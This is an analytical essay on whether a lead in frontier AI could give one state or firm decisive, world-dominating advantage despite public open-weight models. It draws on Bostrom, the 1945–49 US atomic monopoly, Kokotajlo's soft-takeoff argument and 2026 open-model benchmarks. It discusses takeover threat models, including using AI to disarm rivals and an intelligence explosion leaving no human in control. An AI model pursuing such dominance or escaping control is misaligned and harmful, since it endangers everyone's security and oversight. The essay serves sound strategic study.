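# Can a lead in frontier AI give one state or firm a decisive advantage when strong models are public?

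## Decisive strategic advantage and the claim about public models

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the holder "to achieve complete world domination". He was considering the possibility that the first company or government to build a machine far more intelligent than people could go on to control everyone else.

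Every few months, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. They mostly keep these models on their own computers and sell access. Other developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish models that anyone can download, and the best of these trail the best closed models by months. Some people conclude that no state can dominate the others with a tool they all have, while others think a lead of a few months may be enough.

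### What would count as decisive

Bostrom's threshold for a decisive strategic advantage is high and changes over time. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. A nuclear-armed state can wreck a rival's cities without being able to govern the rival, and lasting domination might require that nobody can overturn it later.

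The definition includes "other" advantages, so a decisive advantage need not come from technology alone. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader cited the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down a large empire. Others replied that European diseases accounted for much of the Spanish success and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards. It would be similarly hard to tell how much a better AI model helped one state dominate others, because that state would also have chips, factories, allies and perhaps nuclear weapons.

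Most writers have a military advantage in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes the holder as able to take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. (The paper defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists the means that believers in such an advantage expect AI to provide: coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate, and missile defences good enough to undermine mutual assured destruction. The main obstacle is the second strike, a nuclear power's ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that an attacker would have to push the expected harm from retaliation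 below a disastrous level, which would require several demanding technical conditions to hold.

The economic form of decisive advantage concerns income. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND model of two competing economies, uses the phrase for a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. A state could have such a lead and still be unable to disarm any rival.

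The political form is control over what other people and governments may decide. It can also be domestic. A faction or firm that seized its own state would dominate its fellow citizens, even if its country had no lead over foreign rivals. Patell and Guest's definition, which borrows from forthcoming work by Coates, covers all three forms. It is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely.

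### Weights, compute and two ways of being behind

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer produces by running a training procedure over enormous quantities of data. Training uses a great deal of compute, the capacity of the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, but the developer does it only once per model. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. It uses some compute every time, though far less than training.

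When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and train it further. The public frontier is the most capable model whose weights anyone can download at a given time. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the result of all the training compute, but no chips. A state with ten times as many chips as a rival can run roughly ten times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work on a problem for longer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts American AI computing infrastructure at about ten times China's, but uses the figure to argue that such resources have not produced a lasting gap in what the models can do.

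*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) considers what would happen if developers promptly released their source code and scientific insights. Bostrom expected that, with algorithms equal, differences in performance would come mainly from unequal access to computation and data. Publishing weights narrows the gap more than publishing code does, because recipients can skip the large training run. They still differ in how much compute they have for inference and further training.

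A follower's distance from the leader can be measured as a lag, which is how much later the follower reaches a capability, or as a capability gap, which is the difference in what the two can do at the same moment. Suppose progress came in levels and the follower reached each level exactly six months after the leader. If the leader climbs one level every six months, the follower stays one level behind. If the leader speeds up to one level a month for half a year, the follower ends up six levels behind, even though its lag is still six months.

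In symbols, if L(t) is the leader's level at time t and τ is the lag, the gap is L(t) − L(t − τ). At a steady pace that is simply pace times lag. If the pace rises, a constant lag goes with a widening gap. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks to nothing after a time τ. (Nobody has an agreed scale of levels, and the size of a measured gap depends on the test, so this is a way of keeping the ideas apart and no more.)

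How much a lag of months matters therefore depends on how fast the leader is moving. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the same reading group, lists Bostrom's categories for the speed of a transition from human-level AI to superintelligence: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-month lag would matter little in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the leader could finish the transition before the follower began it.

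### The claim in four steps

The argument that public models rule out dominance, unless someone gets well ahead of them, goes as follows:

1. Published weights give every state the same baseline.
2. An equal baseline gives no state an edge over another.
3. Only a lead beyond the baseline could be decisive.
4. Training restraint, meaning any agreed, imposed or voluntary limit on training models above a set level, prevents such a lead.

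The idea behind the opening steps dates back to at least 2015, when, as Bostrom quotes him, Elon Musk, a founder of OpenAI, said that if everyone has AI powers then no small set of people can have AI superpower. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer monopolises the benefits. He was much less sure that openness was good overall, since close competition also makes it harder for a careful leader to pause. The AI Safety Book's *What is an AI singleton?* also says that a single AI is more likely to gain lasting power over everyone if AI development is monopolised than if it is decentralised. The idea behind the last step appears in Patell and Guest's list of ways to avoid creating a decisive advantage at all, which includes deliberately preserving an international balance of capabilities and refraining from building superintelligence.

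The claim that published weights give every state the same baseline would be false if states got very different capabilities from the same file. Their results could differ because of hardware or skill. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that stolen models let a competitor catch up only if it knows how to use and improve them, and the same condition applies to downloaded models. The baseline also lasts only as long as capable developers keep publishing. If they stopped, every state would still have the same model, but it would become outdated and a rival's closed model would surpass it.

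The statement that an equal baseline gives no one an edge is the most vulnerable of the four as it stands. It would be refuted if two states had equally good models and one pulled far ahead in wealth or arms because of how it used them. There are reasons to expect such cases. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of factorisation, the breaking of large numbers into primes. Much encryption depends on this being difficult. AI agents can test a thousand new factorisation algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. If discovery works like that, the state that can afford more attempts with the same model will tend to find more, and advantage will depend more on abundant compute than on scarce experts.

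Bostrom reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Computing power is fairly easy to buy with existing wealth, so if everyone had the same algorithms, influence over the future would more closely match the wealth and power people already have. A shared model could also help a state with many missiles more than a state with few. The claim about public models therefore holds only in a narrower form, that the weights themselves give no one an advantage but may increase advantages states already have.

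The claim that only a lead beyond the baseline could be decisive means that such a lead is necessary, not that it is sufficient, so a leader that failed to dominate anyone would not refute it. Dominance without a lead in models would. A state or firm might achieve that through accumulated compute and industry, as happens in some runs of the RAND model that reach economic dominance. Public models might also be good enough to let an already well-armed state disarm a weaker one. Widespread destructive power would not refute the claim. Bostrom imagines a future in which engineering a devastating microorganism is cheap and protecting against it is prohibitively expensive. Many actors could then ruin everyone, but none of them would dominate the others.

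The argument for training restraint follows from the formula for the gap. If the leader stops at some level, a follower with a lag of τ reaches that level τ later, and the gap closes. The argument fails if leads can grow some other way, or if someone breaks out, meaning they leave or cheat on the limit to get ahead before others can respond. A model that its developer trained before the limit and never released would also keep its owner ahead for a while. A cap on training does not change anyone's inference compute, factories or weapons.

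Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss threatening to sabotage rivals' AI projects, a different means to the same end, and raise a problem that would develop more slowly. Algorithms and chips can improve without any one giant data centre, so progress would continue until giant data centres were no longer necessary. A training limit would face the same problem, and breakout would get easier every year.

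### A threshold or a distance

The argument depends on whether dominance comes from reaching a certain level of capability or from being far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the present frontier capability level 1, or CL-1, and the levels after it CL-2, CL-3 and so on. People who want to race to AGI seem to imagine some level, CL-N, that gives its holder a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those at CL-(N−1). But progress may be more continuous, with no single decisive step. In that case, a state at CL-30 could dominate rivals at CL-15 but not rivals at CL-29.

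If there is a capability threshold for decisive advantage, public models one level below it offer no protection. The size of the capability gap then matters far less than the time lag, which is how long the leader has to act. A leader that reaches CL-N three weeks before its follower, but needs two years to build whatever CL-N makes possible, has gained little unless it can also stop the follower from reaching CL-N.

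If a decisive advantage depends on distance, the public frontier protects everyone as long as the leader's pace times the public lag stays below the required distance. If that distance were fifteen levels, a figure chosen only for illustration, a leader gaining one level every six months would need a lead of seven and a half years, far more than any lag of months. For a six-month lag to be worth fifteen levels, the leader would have to gain two and a half levels a month. On this view, the dangerous case is sharp acceleration, which might follow if AI systems took over the work of improving AI systems.

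The two views also have different implications for a limit on training. If there is a threshold, the limit must be set below CL-N, but nobody knows where that is, and a single undetected violation might give the violator a decisive advantage. If the size of the lead matters instead, a violator has to get far ahead, which gives others time to notice and respond.

For most technologies, history suggests that the size of a lead matters more than crossing a particular capability threshold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which a better model cannot quickly supply. Thresholds are more plausible for particular military tasks.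 AI-based intelligence work might make it much easier to locate an enemy's warheads and missile submarines, and finding all of them is very different in practice from finding nearly all. Gradual improvements in models could therefore produce an abrupt change in military advantage.

### Whether a lead of months could be enough

The best-known claim that a lead in frontier AI could be decisive comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he calls it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors. Months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Amadori and colleagues treat this as part of what they call the dominance doctrine, the view that automated AI research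 turns even a small initial lead into an insurmountable one. They also quote a prediction in an Anthropic pitch deck that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles.

Aschenbrenner's timetable shows how much a decisive advantage depends on the intelligence explosion. He expects superintelligence to leave other militaries hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", and the leader's economy to dwarf the rest within at most a decade. If the lead stayed at a few months, rivals would catch up long before either happened, so the lead has to widen or the leader has to use it to stop the others. Amadori and colleagues describe the second course, in which the leader uses threats or force to shut down every other AI programme and make its position permanent. But a state that could do that to a nuclear power would already have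 most of a decisive advantage.

There are several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. Brundage and Werner (2025), whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use as a sceptical baseline, think that returns to more compute and data diminish, so pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that rivals could steal the leader's weights or sabotage its data centres, and that an intelligence explosion might leave no human in control of the leading systems, in which case no state would hold the advantage. They do not call any of these points conclusive.

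Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence checks even states with very powerful technology. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* takes the opposing view that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold and let the leader build it faster than others could counter it. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that an AI-enabled decisive advantage is possible, and they report that Coates finds it unlikely. They also warn that rivals might go to war to prevent such an advantage merely because they fear it.

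Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the economic version of the objection in Grace's reading group. He calculated that a project whose productivity rose a thousandfold would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He allowed that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the common view that no one can gain such an advantage when progress is gradual and several rivals are close together. He argues by analogy with historical conquests and monopolies, and presents this as one argument among many.

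## The American atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American atomic monopoly from the Trinity test of 16 July 1945, the first nuclear explosion, to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to the historian Gordin (2010), whose book *Red Cloud at Dawn* covers the period, this was the only time the world has had a single nuclear power. If sole possession of a new weapon brings dominance, the United States should have gained it in those four years.

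In some ways the American lead was greater than any AI company's today. The Soviet Union had no bomb, whereas rivals of a leading AI company usually have a model some months behind. The United States had also come out of the war relatively unscathed, while continental Europe was in ruins, Britain was close to a financial crisis and the Soviet Union was busy with reconstruction (Battle, 2026, *Atomic Cowboys*).

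### Few bombs and fewer bombers

Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that created the Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The official total for that year was 170, according to the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). Gartner's table *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, in the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, gives higher numbers for every year.

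| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Of the two series on the size of the American stockpile, the official one is probably more reliable, since it rests on the government's own records. Both show a tiny stockpile until 1947 and rapid growth afterwards. By the official count, the United States built four bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949.

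Even these numbers overstate how many bombs the country could have dropped at short notice, because it stored them as components. A well-trained team needed two days to put one together, and the wartime teams had gone back to civilian life. In early 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission probably had parts for seven bombs and no assembled weapons. President Truman was shocked when he learned how small the stockpile was. Within weeks of Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces had asked for at least 123 bombs, and ideally 466.

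*The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) records that the first means of delivery was a B-29 carrying one bomb. At the start of 1948 the Air Force had 32 working B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs, all in the 509th Bombardment Group in New Mexico. Six crews were fully qualified to drop an atomic bomb, and the Air Force could have assembled another fourteen in an emergency. Up to a fifth of the target cities were too far away for a crew to fly back.

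Bombing accuracy was also poor. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack on an air base at Dayton, Ohio. His crews flew at combat height, at night and in bad weather, and made 303 simulated bomb runs. About two thirds missed by more than 7,000 feet, too far for the bombs of the time to damage the target.

American war plans called for more atomic bombs than the country had. A July 1947 plan assigned 34 bombs to 24 Soviet cities and assumed that 100 to 200 would be available, but the official stockpile that year was 13. A January 1949 plan raised the target to 133 bombs on 70 cities, and the Air Force's chief of staff said he lacked the means to carry it out.

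### What the United States tried to get with the bomb

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, expected the bomb to be a "master card" in settling the great postwar questions. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki he changed his mind and, as *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020) recounts, joined Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson in seeking international control of atomic weapons. Truman shared Stimson's early confidence. A book review in American Scientist says he felt empowered by news of the Trinity test when he was at the Potsdam summit the next day. He gave Stalin only a hint about the weapon.

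International control became American policy in 1946. In June the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations an agency that would control and inspect atomic activities everywhere, and whose punishments no country could veto. Admiral Chester Nimitz advised Baruch to use the monopoly to win effective international control. But the Soviet Union rejected inspections and the loss of its veto. It wanted the Americans to destroy their stockpile before it gave guarantees, and the Americans wanted guarantees before they gave up their weapons programme. By the summer of 1947 the talks were plainly making no progress.

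*Sharing the Atom Bomb* blames the Cold War for the lack of an agreement between the two powers, and holds that they might well have reached one if American leaders had followed the Stimson–Acheson approach. That is hard to establish, since few American officials doubted that Stalin was already building a bomb. The monopoly was also a weaker bargaining chip than Nimitz supposed. Moscow had little reason to accept a limit on future bombs, because it would have had to give up its own weapon in return for protection it mostly had already, as the United States was tired of war and unlikely to attack.

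In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones of occupied Germany. The Soviet Union responded by closing the land and water routes to western Berlin, home to two million people. The Americans and British began supplying the city by air, and Washington sent B-29s to Britain and Germany. British Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin had suggested sending more bombers to Europe. He did not expect them to have much military effect, but he wanted to convince Moscow that the West was serious. None of the bomber groups sent could drop an atomic bomb, because the planes modified to carry it belonged to another group, the 509th.

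The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after almost eleven months of flights. The airlift did far more than the bombers to defeat it. Fear of the bomb may have been one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, but the Americans got no identifiable concession from it. The monopoly had not prevented the blockade or the communist takeover in Prague in February 1948.

### Why the monopoly brought so little

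The small stockpile largely explains why the American lead was not decisive in 1946 and 1947, when a full atomic attack would have left most of the Soviet Union's cities standing. It explains less about 1949, when the United States had 170 bombs, and still less about the following decade. Norris, writing about the whole arms race, argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to better missiles, and that superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of". His judgement covers years when the Soviet Union could retaliate, so it is only indirect evidence about the monopoly.

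Throughout these years, the Soviet threat to Western Europe in effect counterbalanced the American bomb. American planners estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions and overrun most of Europe in 45 days. By mid-1947 the United States had one division there. The planners therefore expected to retreat to the Pyrenees and bomb Soviet cities from Britain, Egypt or Okinawa. Their estimates may have been too high, but American leaders acted on them.

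Bombing would not have given the United States control of the Soviet Union either. Air Force leaders told Congress in 1948 that they did not expect an atomic offensive to knock the Soviet Union out at once. Defence Secretary James Forrestal cited the difficulty of occupying Germany and Japan and suggested that occupying a devastated Soviet Union would be even harder. *Could America have taken over the world after WWII*, a popular article from Sandboxx News, similarly concludes that the United States probably could not have taken over the world with nuclear weapons, and that it arguably gained its later dominance through diplomacy, economic pressure and deterrence.

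American leaders were also unwilling to start a war, though some planners considered striking first. In October 1945, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that stopping an atomic attack at its source would normally require a first strike. But the war plans of the period assumed that the Soviet Union would open the fighting. When Truman heard the 1948 plan, he asked for an alternative without atomic bombs, partly because the American people might not allow their use for aggressive purposes. Forrestal told the Joint Chiefs to ignore the request. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke publicly in favour of a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the idea the next day. This reluctance is hard to separate from the shortage of bombs, because for most of the monopoly Truman could not have disarmed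 the Soviet Union and so never had to decide whether to do it.

Finally, spies shortened the lead. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, credits the speed of the Soviet programme to the Soviet scientists' own work, to spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team on the Manhattan Project, and to a full account of their methods that American scientists had published. That account appears to be the Smyth Report, which set out the basic science of fission soon after Hiroshima but not how to engineer a bomb. Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from the spying: the Soviet Union had agents inside the American project and still needed four more years. Both observations hold. Stolen designs saved time, but they did not supply uranium or the plants to process it. (A stolen AI model would need no such plants, only chips to run on.)

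It is unclear how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, once thought that a shortage of uranium would keep the Soviets twenty years behind. In December 1947 the CIA expected a Soviet bomb in 1953, or in 1951 at the earliest, though the Air Force's intelligence chief allowed for 1949. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, argues that the effort against the Soviet Union failed in collection, analysis and dissemination. The American forecasts are therefore a poor guide to when the Soviets would have built a bomb without Fuchs.

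Had the CIA's main estimate been right, the monopoly would have lasted until 1953, when the official US stockpile reached 1,169 weapons. The stockpile would probably have been smaller in that case, since the Soviet test and the Korean War both spurred production. Even so, a few more years would have given the United States a very different monopoly, with several hundred bombs.

### The argument from older and longer leads

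Kokotajlo's case for a decisive advantage in AI depends on leads much longer than four years. He assumes a "soft takeoff", in which AI brings something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with continuous progress and many competitors. He argues that even then, there is at least a 30% chance that a single project could dominate everyone else if it chose to.

He starts from Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 90% of the time. He thinks that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state would have had at least that large an edge over the entire world as it was thirty years earlier. One of his examples is the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910. He also cites warships. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the *Dreadnought* and its successors did the same to later fleets. He expects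 that aircraft could shoot down planes thirty years older until their own ammunition ran out. Small, technologically advanced countries conquered large empires, and in his view any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not stood in the way.

From this, Kokotajlo concludes that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to take over the world. He reasons that if technology moves 10 times faster, a three-year lead should be enough, and if it moves 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or under four months, should be.

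Most of the evidence compares a state with the past, and no state has ever been thirty years ahead of its strongest contemporaries. The colonial cases do involve real opponents, but the conquerors had help from disease and local allies. The great powers also kept one another in check, as rival AI developers would. The dreadnoughts suggest that such a lead is hard to keep, since other industrial powers began building their own within a few years and the naval race started again. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian.

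He also has to explain how an AI project could hold a lead when no industrial power managed to. He imagines projects that either publish their discoveries or keep them secret. Everyone can use the published ones, so the project with the most secrets stays ahead, even without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home and failed, because secrets leak from an entire economy. He thinks a single company could guard its secrets for a few years, since spies and leakers would not work 10 to 100 times faster just because research did.

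Readers objected that a company that sold nothing would run short of money while the rest of the economy boomed. Kokotajlo accepted much of this, but suggested that a government could tax the whole booming economy and spend the money on one secret project.

### The mistake, and what is left

Kokotajlo later added a note to the post warning readers of a big mistake in the argument. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

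Suppose a project holds secrets worth three years of progress at today's pace. If progress becomes ten times faster and the stock of secrets stays the same, rivals can cover the distance in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the project would need ten times as many secrets. What happens to the lead depends on where the leader's progress comes from:

- If every project keeps all its discoveries to itself, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays constant. This is the widening capability gap at a fixed lag.
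- If the leader makes only 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public work, its advantage in ideas grows slightly, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

In the second case, all else being equal, keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo answered "maybe" and said that a model built that way would probably be better. It would also be less favourable to his original conclusion. If dominance takes thirty years' worth of ideas at the old pace, faster progress lets the leader reach that total sooner. But the leader still has to find that many ideas nobody else has, so acceleration alone would bring it no closer to dominance.

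Kokotajlo still holds that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a soft takeoff, and that technological leads of this length are fairly common today. He no longer expects such a lead to last when progress is spread over many projects, so his argument now depends on research being concentrated. He thinks it would probably be enough for a single company to do about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily. Christiano expects this to take less and less time as progress accelerates, but he does not expect it of smaller actors such as companies.

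Published models add to the progress that every project shares, so on this account they shorten the leader's head start. They do less to shorten it when the leader produces much of the progress itself and publishes none of it.

### Time, means and will

The American monopoly lasted a little over four years. If AI sped up technological progress by Kokotajlo's factors of 10 or 100, the same amount of progress would take about five months or about two weeks. A six-month AI lead would equal five years of ordinary progress at the lower speed, only slightly longer than the monopoly that failed to bring dominance, and fifty years at the higher speed, which exceeds his thirty-year mark. Whether a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends heavily on how much AI speeds up technology, which we cannot learn from the atomic case.

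The atomic monopoly does show that a lead is worth little until its holder can use it. The United States could build a bomb in 1945 but had almost no arsenal until 1948 or 1949, so much of the monopoly passed before the country could exploit it. AI would shorten some of this delay. A developer with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a finished model, and could use them at once for research or cyberattacks. But if the advantage depends on new missiles, drones or submarine detectors, somebody still has to build them, and AI may speed up manufacturing less than research.

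Willingness to use a lead also depends on how long its holder expects it to last. Asterisk reports that the Soviet test surprised everyone, even the people who had more or less predicted its date. A government that expected its monopoly to last until 1953 had no pressing reason to act in 1949. If it had known the monopoly would end that year, it might have been under much more pressure to attack. American restraint came from a particular president, who worried about what his public would accept and had few bombs. A different leader with a larger arsenal might have chosen differently.

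## Kimi K3 and what public weights make equal

The Soviet Union needed four years to match the American atomic bomb, but a government that wanted a strong AI model in the summer of 2026 could download one. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and ten days later it published the weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight release up to then, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). If published weights give every state the same baseline, and an equal baseline gives no state an edge, the effect should be visible with K3.

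### How close K3 came to the closed models

K3 came very close to the leading closed models on general tests. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from about a dozen benchmarks. That month's leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 60 and 59. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had led the public models with 51. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat both closed models in tests of website coding by the evaluator Arena. In Arena's broader text ranking, K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June.

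Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up, and the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. K3 scored above Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had replaced only in June. K3 was therefore weeks late on that index, which would explain the estimate.

Moonshot itself wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, found K3 brittle in a way that suggested it had been tuned to the benchmarks at the expense of other tasks. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the comparison.) Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind, and at least four. He noted that its scores came from running it at maximum effort, which typically used far more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and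 writes) than Fable or Sol used on similar tests.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found K3 far behind the best American models on offensive cyber tasks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, K3 never got as far as running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results. The models' owners would, and dominance depends on what the owners can do.

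### What it takes to run K3

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Its parameters are divided into 896 blocks, and each token passes through only 16 of them at a time, or about 104 billion parameters. This keeps the arithmetic per token low, but the hardware must still hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory because any block may be needed next.

K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, and 2.8 terabytes at eight bits. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so K3 needs at least two such servers just to hold its weights. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for models of roughly 120 billion parameters. K3 has more than twenty times as many parameters.

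Almost any government, university or medium-sized company can afford two or three servers. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes how the security firm Irregular ran K3 itself. Individuals have to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. Hardware requirements are also rising. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 5 terabytes.

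K3 supports the claim that published weights give every state the same baseline, as long as the baseline means having a working copy, but one copy is of limited use to a state.

### How far behind the public frontier is

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model available and looked back for the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. They counted the days between the two dates as the lag, then averaged the lags.

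The length of the lag depends heavily on what "significantly" means. The researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is generous, since an open model can pass it while probably being worse. When they simply required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

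Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. That falls between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5), which would put K2.6 five to eight months behind. But the uncertainty range on its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so it might have been level with much newer models. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

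The capability gap over the same months averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI separately found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it rises about 4.7 points in four months and 7 in six, and an 8-point gap corresponds to nearly seven months. The stricter six-month lag fits the measured gap better, so I would treat four months as the low end.

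Two other things make public models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune harder for the public ones, and that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post acknowledges that some private benchmarks tested the open models through outside hosts, which may have run them poorly and inflated the gap.

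Epoch AI's May figure predates K3, and its later estimates each cover a single skill. It found a gap of about seven months on a furniture assembly test in September, and of six to seven months in cyber in October. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a UK AISI estimate that open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months.

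A lag measured in months also doesn't show how much the capability gap varies. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on 17 June, but Fable 5 scored nine points higher than GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. A month later, K3 had cut that gap to three points. Mowshowitz thinks K3's lag is shorter than those of earlier open models but adds that "the months are denser now", meaning that the gap widens even if the lag in months stays constant.

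### Open against closed, China against the United States

Epoch AI measures the lag of Chinese models separately from the lag of public models, though commentators often treat the two as the same. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American leaders, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports.

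China's lag and the public lag are different quantities, though they overlap because the strongest open models since 2025 have come from Chinese laboratories. OpenAI and Google have published weights for some of their smaller models, and Alibaba has kept some of its best ones closed. If a Chinese company built a model equal to Fable 5 and kept it private, China's lag would disappear but the public lag would grow. Every other state would then face two leaders instead of one. The claim about public models depends only on what anyone can download.

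### The same weights and unequal amounts of work

How much work a state can get out of AI depends roughly on three things:

usable AI labour ≈ model quality × number of copies running × speed of each copy

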